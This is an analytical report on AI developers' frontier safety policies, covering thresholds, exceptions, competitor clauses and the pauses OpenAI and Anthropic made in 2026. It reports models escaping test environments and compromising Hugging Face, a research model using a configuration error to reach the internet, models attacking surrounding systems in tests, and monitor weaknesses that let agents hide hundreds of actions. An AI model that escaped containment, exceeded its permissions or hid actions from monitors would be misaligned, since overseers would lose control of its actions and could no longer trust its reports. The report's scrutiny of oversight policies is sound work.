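# Exceptions and pause triggers in AI developers' safety policies

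## What AI developers' safety policies promise and how the promises are built

A safety policy, or frontier safety framework, is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The usual concerns are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research. In most of these documents, the developer names levels of ability at which a model would need more protection (capability thresholds), promises to test for them, and describes the safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches them. Some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, are meant to prevent misuse. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run without any filter.

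The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put the first such policy into effect in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) later described it as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist but could appear quickly as models improved. The company made its promises conditional, committing to take certain precautions if a model gained certain abilities. A fixed list of precautions would probably have been too strict for the chatbots of 2023 or too weak for later models. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy this structure and that governments would act on the evidence it produced. By its own account, rivals did copy it, but safety has so far gained little support in the US federal government.

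### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. When sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, only those three had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The signatories agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and to put the necessary safeguards in place, and many then wrote policies. The 2025 edition of METR's report lists twelve companies with a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from the same period, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

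The twelve texts share a form more than they share a content. When METR checked them for common elements, it found safeguards for deployment in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. It also found provisions for updating the policy in all twelve. So every developer on the list kept a way to change its promises, and a third of them had published no condition under which they would stop building. (METR's table records only whether an element is present. A firm halt and a vague one count the same.)

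These policies are voluntary in that the developer writes them, decides what they mean and can change them. However, some laws now attach duties to them. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Anthropic has used its freedom to revise its policy more visibly than most developers. By the summer of 2026, the policy had gone through nine versions. The ninth, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed it as the newest in November.

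### One commitment taken apart

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, shows clearly how a single promise works in its section on biological weapons. In brief, if Anthropic could not rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such a weapon, it had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. If those safeguards were late, it had to restrict the model. The promise has a threshold, a test, a required safeguard and a consequence, and each of these four parts can include a condition.

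Anthropic named the threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concerns "significant" help to someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. An appendix clarifies "significant" by comparing what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model against what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. In both cases the attacker has funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. According to METR, OpenAI instead measures against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. A baseline fixed in the past keeps the threshold where it is while public tools improve. If the baseline moved with the market, a model could pass because its rivals were already just as dangerous. Anthropic also conceded that it was uncertain how to pick a specific threshold.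 It did not publish its working list of worrying biological capabilities, which it regards as sensitive, so outsiders cannot apply the threshold themselves.

Anthropic tests a model in two stages. It first checks whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one it examined in full, which means either that effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) has increased fourfold or that six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. If the model meets neither condition, it needs no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides otherwise. If it meets either one, Anthropic carries out a comprehensive assessment. Staff must map the likely routes to harm, test versions of the model without its safety training, allow for the tools a realistic attacker would have, and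 forecast how further work might raise the results. If they cannot show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, Anthropic treats it as having crossed it.

That default is a strong feature that leans toward caution. But two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the showing is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, only receive the decision before a release. The evidence can also be unclear. In 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those passes did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results stayed ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived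 by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says that in cases like this it put the safeguards in place anyway, and it activated them for relevant models in May 2025.

Those safeguards are called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the security safeguards must protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and terrorist organisations. The security requirement excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Version 2.2 widened the exclusions slightly in the same month that ASL-3 came into use. It excluded all sophisticated insiders, where earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Anthropic's change log argues that the biological scenario involves large numbers of people reaching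 an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filters) is more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is sensible as far as it goes, but Anthropic both made it and judged it, and was about to have to meet the standard in question.

If the safeguards are not ready, under version 2.2 the two decision-makers may first approve interim measures that give "the same level of assurance" by faster or simpler means. Much depends on whether the measures are judged equivalent, and the same people who judged the test decide this. Anthropic withdraws the model, or deletes its weights if the problem is security, only if such measures fall short, and it expected that this would rarely be necessary. Training has a separate rule, which can require a pause.

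Anthropic's current policy keeps the threshold but loosens the commitments attached to it. For biological weapons of a known kind, Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. It also recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that their models will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. The policy's entry for these weapons no longer specifies what happens if the protections lapse. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

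### Exceptions, exits and triggers

An exception is a written provision that releases the developer from a commitment in stated circumstances. Under an ordinary exception in Version 2.2, Anthropic may give trusted users, such as vetted partners, a model with reduced safeguards if other controls provide equivalent assurance. Exit is a wider term for any route by which a developer can avoid what a commitment requires without breaking its policy, whether or not the text labels that route an exception. For example, the definition of "notably more capable" provides an exit, though nobody would call it an exception, because a model that stays under the fourfold mark avoids the comprehensive assessment.

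A pause trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges the developer to stop or delay training, internal use or release. Developers can also delay by choice, without a trigger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and that its chief executive presented this as a proactive step that no incident had prompted.

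The effect of a competitor clause depends on what other developers do. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if another company passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Amendment power is the developer's right to change its own policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. This power is broader than any single exception because it applies to the whole policy, including the exceptions.

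### Unmet condition, exception, amendment, breach

A developer that releases a powerful model without an expected safeguard may have broken its promise, as critics tend to say, but there are three other possible explanations. An invented company helps to distinguish them. Suppose Tern Labs has promised to hold back any model that helps novices produce a known pathogen until a filter against such requests is working. Its policy lets vaccine laboratories use a model without the filter, and its board may revise the policy.

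In one scenario, Tern runs a trial and finds that novices with the model do no better than novices with a search engine. The condition is not met, so Tern has no obligation to use the filter, and it releases the model without it.

If the novices instead do much better, and Tern keeps the model from the public but gives twenty vaccine laboratories access without the filter, Tern has used an exception. The commitment applied, but the text released Tern from part of it.

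Or suppose the filter is behind schedule. The novices in the trial worked in pairs, and Tern's board amends the policy to say "novices working alone" instead of "novices", posts the new version and releases the model the next day. Tern complies with its policy on the day of release, but people had relied on the earlier version.

In the last scenario, the novices do better, the filter is late, no exception applies, and the policy's text is unchanged. Tern breaches the policy by releasing the model anyway.

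All four cases look much alike to an outsider, because in each one a model is in use without the filter, but they require different checks. An outsider needs the test results to confirm an unmet condition, evidence that the stated circumstances existed to check an exception, and the old text and the reasons for the change to check an amendment. Only the breach violates the policy as written, so a clean compliance record doesn't show whether the developer has used exceptions or amended the policy.

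Real cases are harder to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy allowed. This was technically a breach, though a very small one, and the company said the extra days had improved the tests. It then amended the policy to extend the interval to six months. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, so that condition was unmet. In the same notice it admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Later that month version 3.0 made a large amendment, removing the commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate, though Williams and Freund point out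 that the competitor clause had already made that commitment conditional.

Most of these conditions have a decent reason behind them. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Interim measures can contain a risk until the full safeguard is ready, and a policy that nobody could amend would soon require outdated tests. The competitor clause addresses a real worry that one company's restraint achieves little if a less careful rival carries on. A reader might well accept each clause individually. But a developer that wants to avoid a commitment may need only one of them to apply, so a series of reasonable exceptions could together make the commitment too weak.

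## Pause triggers: what starts a halt and what ends it

A promise to pause probably disadvantages a developer more than any other commitment in a safety policy, because its rivals keep working while it waits. A complete pause provision has five parts: a trigger, a person or body that decides whether the trigger has been met, a scope (which work stops), exemptions (which work may continue), and a condition for resuming. If a developer leaves one of these open, it has to settle it later, when a model is half trained and customers are waiting.

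OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal system that monitors models during training and testing. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause only the suspect activity. The rule's best feature is that it favours stopping when staff are in doubt. However, OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so an hour may pass before anything stops. The post also gives no condition for restarting.

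Promises about whole models need the same five parts, but developers have settled far fewer of them in advance.

### What the main texts promise

The broadest promise comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed in Seoul. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not apply mitigations that kept the risk below them. The promise covers training as well as release and has no exemptions. The trigger is much weaker, because a company meets it only by concluding that mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds, and a company that still hopes to find better ones has not concluded that. The signatories also judge their own mitigations. Presumably a halt would end when a company found a mitigation that worked, but the commitment has no resumption condition.

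Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a far more exact rule for training. It applied when a model needed the ASL-3 security standard against theft and Anthropic had not yet met that standard. Anthropic would then monitor any new model during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. If the new model became as capable as the one that needed protection, Anthropic would pause training until it had met the standard and established that it was sufficient for the new model.

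Anthropic measured "as capable" in effective compute. Suppose the model that needs protection stands at 100 units and the company plans a successor at 400. Without the security standard, training can run up to 100 units but must then stop. The reasoning seems to be that a thief gains nothing new from a partly trained model weaker than one that already exists. Anthropic stated in a footnote that meeting the security standard was enough for training to continue, even if the safeguards for release, such as misuse filters, weren't ready. That makes sense for a model that customers can't use yet, but it doesn't address what the model might do inside the company.

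The policy also committed Anthropic to prepare for a pause by writing internal procedures for stopping training, running exercises and warning internal stakeholders that pauses could happen. These are modest commitments, but a sudden halt to a large training run disrupts many teams, and a company that has rehearsed one has less reason to avoid it.

However, the rule covered only models that needed ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. For higher thresholds, such as a dramatic acceleration of AI research, Anthropic expected to need a stricter standard called ASL-4, which it had not yet described. It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it.

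Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause in February 2026, in large part because of competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the newer policy, under which Anthropic is to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" when it has a lead over its rivals. According to the scenario, the delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or until it has used up its lead, so the delay could end before the model is safe.

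Google DeepMind and Meta have written shorter provisions. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level before mitigations were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. A pause was therefore one option among several. In the September 2025 version, the company relied on reviews of a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) before launching a model that had reached a threshold. Meta, in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, more bluntly promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios if the company could not mitigate the risk. Meta's threshold is hard to reach, since a model that merely matched what other tools could do would not "uniquely" enable anything.

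### Is it enough to specify the safeguards?

Events in 2026 tested OpenAI's text harder than any of these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. A model reaches High if it makes an existing kind of threat significantly worse, and Critical if it could open up a new kind. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help.

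For every Critical threshold, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This condition is ambiguous. If "specified" is a verb, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down which safeguards are necessary. If it is an adjective, OpenAI must actually have the safeguards it named. The first reading is more natural, because "would meet" suits a planned safeguard better than a working one. The cybersecurity entry supports the same reading, because it instead requires OpenAI to specify "standards", which can be written down but not installed. Specifying the safeguards therefore appears to be enough to end the halt.

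Finishing a written standard ends the halt, but it is not enough to comply with the rest of the framework. In a separate section, OpenAI requires systems that reach Critical to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. For example, if tests show a Critical capability on Monday and OpenAI finishes the standard on Tuesday, the halt ends on Tuesday. On Wednesday, training may continue only if the safeguards in operation are sufficient for that stage of the work. If they are not, it is hard to see how OpenAI could continue and still comply, although the separate section doesn't mention a halt.

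The procedure is also less detailed for training than for release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework lists three findings it can make, all about a proposed deployment: recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or ask for better safeguards. The group only advises. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints its members, makes the final decision, and may decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

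OpenAI's April 2025 framework also did not specify a standard for Critical models. Its required security practices and its examples of other safeguards were for High models only. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but did not promise to. On 18 August 2026, when a model was close to the threshold, OpenAI still described changes to the framework as future work.

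### Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In its first halt, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

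OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The company used the time to harden its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended.

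Astra, a model still in development that had no part in the July incident, raised a separate problem. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI had come to this view the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Because it had not yet determined that Astra had reached Critical, the halt in its framework did not clearly apply. The framework also calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI acted under that provision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the doubt alone would have counted as crossing the threshold.

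OpenAI's next steps differed from the framework's text in two ways. First, the framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Those requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. Second, the text seems to require only that new controls be specified before work restarts, but OpenAI required each activity to move to an environment that already had them. This is arguably a better arrangement for a company that wants to keep working safely, because it pushes engineers to build the controls, and a written standard provides no protection until they do.

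Eleven days after the partial halt, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first (alignment research tries to make models behave as people intend). It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which was estimated to use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports Axios's suggestion that the halt may have been the first time a leading developer slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

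The large training run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI had put the new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. It also said that OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined to give a release date. The rollout began on 3 September.

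So by the time OpenAI formally recognised the trigger, it had already concluded that the condition for resuming was met. It may have done this in good faith. Under the framework, OpenAI should start work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and a developer that does this well may never need a full halt. But this means we can't tell from the Astra case whether OpenAI would stop everything if a model turned out to be Critical and the safeguards were months away.

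The case for release rested on tests that OpenAI mostly described itself. In one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but applying "sufficiently minimise" still takes much judgement, since about one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals and OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch the rest. The release was also partial, because OpenAI at first kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

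### The September pause and the shelved successor

OpenAI paused again within weeks of Astra's release. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If that is right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before it stopped, but the date may be a misprint for the 20th.

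OpenAI did not publish a resumption condition when the pause began, as far as the coverage shows, but its account of the restart suggests what it wanted. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments and found several ways, including routes to the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and barred internet access for frontier training. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves room for routes that take some effort.

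Outsiders had little chance to check this before training restarted. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their findings show why a company's own word is a weak basis for ending a pause caused by the failure of its safeguards, though they don't show that OpenAI restarted too soon.

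In the other halt that month, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among the year's safety events. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The company could well have been applying its framework, which requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model at High or Critical, and a tendency to exceed instructions would count against the model. It could equally have been making an ordinary decision to hold back a product that wasn't ready. Its brief explanation is consistent with both.

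### Anthropic's delays

On 19 August, Axios reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning.

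A larger set of measures followed on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met the standards it considered necessary, and limited internal use of one model while tests continued. Some headlines described these separate steps as a delay to a release. Smaller research projects continued, and some releases had gone ahead earlier in the month, with two updated models announced on 9 November.

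The main delay is to pretraining. Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it applies before training a new generation of models, and Mathur lists what it is doing to meet them. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, after dozens had already moved, and has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a lot of work for six weeks, but its overall effect is harder to judge because the number of issues fixed doesn't measure how secure the systems have become.

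When training resumes depends on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if in January the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress". This is better than a fixed date because training does not restart automatically after six weeks. Version 2.2, however, required Anthropic to meet a described security standard and show that it was sufficient.

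Anthropic also plans to try out a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances its capabilities, it will wait before using that model to help develop more powerful successors, so that researchers can examine it first. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement and mistakes pass from one generation to the next. A model that hid a flaw could, in principle, help build that flaw into its successor.

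Safety and security work is exempt from the wait. A sensible argument for this is that a strong new model may be the best available tool for finding weaknesses in the company's systems, so a two-week delay could do harm. OpenAI made a similar choice when it moved safety workloads first. But safety work is hard to separate from product work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research that usually also improves the product, and the same people at Anthropic would have to decide how to classify it.

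The wait ends after two weeks, which makes it easy to verify and leaves staff no vague standard to argue over. But the published descriptions specify no consequence for a bad finding during the wait, so Anthropic would have to decide separately to keep the model out of its research. Amodei evidently regards the two weeks Anthropic will try as a start, since the legislation he proposed on the same day would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work.

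Anthropic has one more trigger, which is also its largest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a general pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He adds that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Taken at face value, this is a promise to end the company's main business. But it specifies only what would start a halt, which is a change of belief. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice if safe development became impossible, or why it would then stop. The objection seems right, since Amodei names no evidence that would count, whereas a threshold in a safety policy at least specifies some.

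### Which halts did a policy require?

The table breaks the main cases down into the five parts. It lists the Astra restrictions and OpenAI's large training run separately because they differed in scope and ended at different times.

| Halt in 2026 | Trigger | Who decided | Scope | Work that continued | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research clusters, from July | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet through tools | Workloads cleared one by one | Case-by-case review and new controls |
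| Two-week training pause, summer | Hugging Face incident, by OpenAI's later account | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Not stated | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| Largest planned training run, to 28 August | The incident and early results from Astra | OpenAI | One large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements in place |
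| Astra restrictions, from 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | OpenAI | Astra activities below the new security bar, and release | Activities that met the bar | Meeting the bar; for release, a finding that safeguards were sufficient |
| Frontier training, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Tests of the defences by AI agents | Fixes, better monitoring and no internet access |
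| GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI | Rollout of the model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Next model's pretraining, November to January | Higher internal standards; no incident | Anthropic | Start of pretraining | Smaller research projects | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Some general releases, announced 30 November | Models below Anthropic's own standards | Anthropic | General release of some models; wide internal use of one | Limited internal use of that model | Meeting the standards and finishing the tests |
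| 14-day waiting period, on trial | A new model advances Anthropic's capabilities | Anthropic | Using the model to develop stronger successors | Safety and security work | Fourteen days |

Only the Astra restrictions rest clearly on a written policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place. The two-week training pause is harder to classify because OpenAI's explanations have varied. On 18 August it gave both the incident and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down. The same day it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By 1 September it was describing the pause as something it did after the incident.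 The pause was voluntary if the incident was the reason, but it may have been required if the reason was Astra. People outside the company cannot tell how much of the pause was optional.

OpenAI's written triggers for a halt depend on what a model can do, which staff are meant to learn through planned tests, but OpenAI's halts in July and September were responses to something its models had done. The framework requires less after such events. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it has to validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it does not have to stop anything in the meantime. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar gap, with procedures for stolen weights and severe jailbreaks but no rule that training must halt if a model escapes from a test.

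OpenAI deserves credit for doing more after both incidents than its policy required, but this also shows a weakness in the policy. A company that stops voluntarily may choose differently next time, when the model is more valuable or a competitor is closer. If the framework had required training to stop whenever a model reached the internet without permission, outsiders could have predicted the September pause and complained if it had not happened.

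Discretion is easier to justify for starting a pause than for ending one. Its defenders can fairly say that nobody writing in April 2025 foresaw the events of July 2026, and that a longer list of triggers would have missed them too. Discretion let OpenAI respond within days to a problem its policy didn't cover, and act on Astra before the evidence was conclusive. This is a good reason to allow pauses beyond the listed triggers, as most policies already do. It is a weaker reason to allow discretion over the restart, because by then the company has usually spent weeks preparing the case for going ahead and is under the most pressure to accept it.

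Anthropic describes its November measures as voluntary. Amodei called them first steps towards the law he would like to see and said Anthropic hoped to formalise them over time. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants that law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching progress on safety. This resembles the kind of trigger Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, except that it would bind every company.

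The halts so far have also cost developers fairly little, which limits what we can conclude from them. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted two weeks and 11 days. Anthropic's six-week pause is more substantial in an industry where, as Amodei pointed out, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays" to the company's launches. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that they jumped on the news of the delay. In the LessWrong scenario, by contrast, a paused Anthropic loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day and its managers look for the cheapest fix. The two situations are not really comparable, since the scenario concerns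 a model that the company's own researchers consider unsafe and a halt with no end date, which investors have not yet faced.

Anthropic's delay comes up for review in January. If pretraining starts then, outsiders won't be able to tell without a published standard whether the safeguards had improved enough or the company was just unwilling to wait longer.

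## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, it gave competition as a main reason. Semafor repeated an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy has included some provision about other developers since 2023, and OpenAI's framework has one too.

A lowering competitor clause permits a developer to weaken its safeguards when a rival is careless. A raising clause requires a developer to strengthen them when its rivals are careful, or when it is far enough ahead to accept the delay. A company that knows exactly what its rivals are doing may end up with much the same safeguards under either clause, but the results differ when it doesn't know.

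Suppose that Tern Labs, the invented company from earlier, cannot find out whether its rival Gull filters requests about pathogens. If Tern's policy has a high standard and a lowering clause, Tern must keep its own filter, because it cannot show that Gull lacks one. Under a low standard with a raising clause, the same uncertainty means that Tern needs no filter, because it cannot show that Gull has one.

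Lowering clauses usually rest on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose Gull's unfiltered model creates a 2% chance of a serious attack each year. If Tern then releases a similar model without a filter, the total risk might rise to only 2.1%, since most attackers who would use Tern's model could already use Gull's. Tern's marginal risk would be 0.1 percentage points. If Gull did not exist, the same release might have raised the chance from zero to 2%. Tern's model is equally dangerous in both cases, but it adds less risk when attackers already have Gull's.

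This reasoning is fair when the dangers overlap, as when an attacker needs only one source of help. It is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If Gull's model might sabotage Gull's research and Tern's might sabotage Tern's, the second danger adds to the first. A marginal-risk rule that ignores this difference will probably allow too much risk.

### From an emergency to a footnote

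METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that introduced these policies, already included the idea of an escape clause. It considered what would happen if careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not, and suggested that developers write some flexibility into their policies, with a strict condition on its use. A company that used the clause would have to warn its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

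Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrow exception of this kind. According to the wording quoted by Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI itself also had to be useful for defence in that emergency. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of the policy with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, also described the exception as narrow. The justification was self-defence, or something close to it, and a merely careless competitor would not have qualified.

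In the second version of its policy, Anthropic broadened the clause into the footnote described earlier. Under the March 2025 text, the clause applied if another developer had passed a threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It no longer required that there be a bad actor or that AI help with the defence. Anthropic instead relied on marginal risk, saying it might lower its required safeguards because its own contribution to the risk "would be small".

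The footnote assumed that Anthropic's contribution would be small and did not require the company to show this. But the contribution could be large if Anthropic's model was much stronger than the rival's, or if the rival had not yet crossed the threshold. In the second case, Anthropic would be acting on a forecast about a company whose unreleased models it could not see. If the forecast was wrong, Anthropic could become the first to offer a dangerous model with weakened protection.

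In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The footnote set no minimum level for the safeguards and did not specify when Anthropic would raise them again. Anthropic attached the footnote to the sentence on how it amends the policy, which suggests that the board would have had to approve any lowering. If so, the footnote mainly gave readers advance notice of one possible reason for an amendment. It gave the company little new power, since the board could already amend the policy for any reason.

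### A lower starting point

In version 3.0, Anthropic also argued that its earlier policy had tried to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did, while society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It therefore divided its safeguards into two columns. One lists the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following "unilaterally and unconditionally".

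Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for developers are fairly close for known biological weapons, but much further apart for models that could automate AI research. For those models, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no user, even a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer should also be able to stop its own insiders, including the chief executive, from misusing the model. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold consists of ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development, tests of how its models behave, better attacks on its own filters, and published reports on all of this. The work is useful, but the plan does not specify how low the risk must be before Anthropic may continue. If a model dramatically accelerated AI progress,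 the March 2025 policy required at least enough security to protect its weights from state-level attackers.

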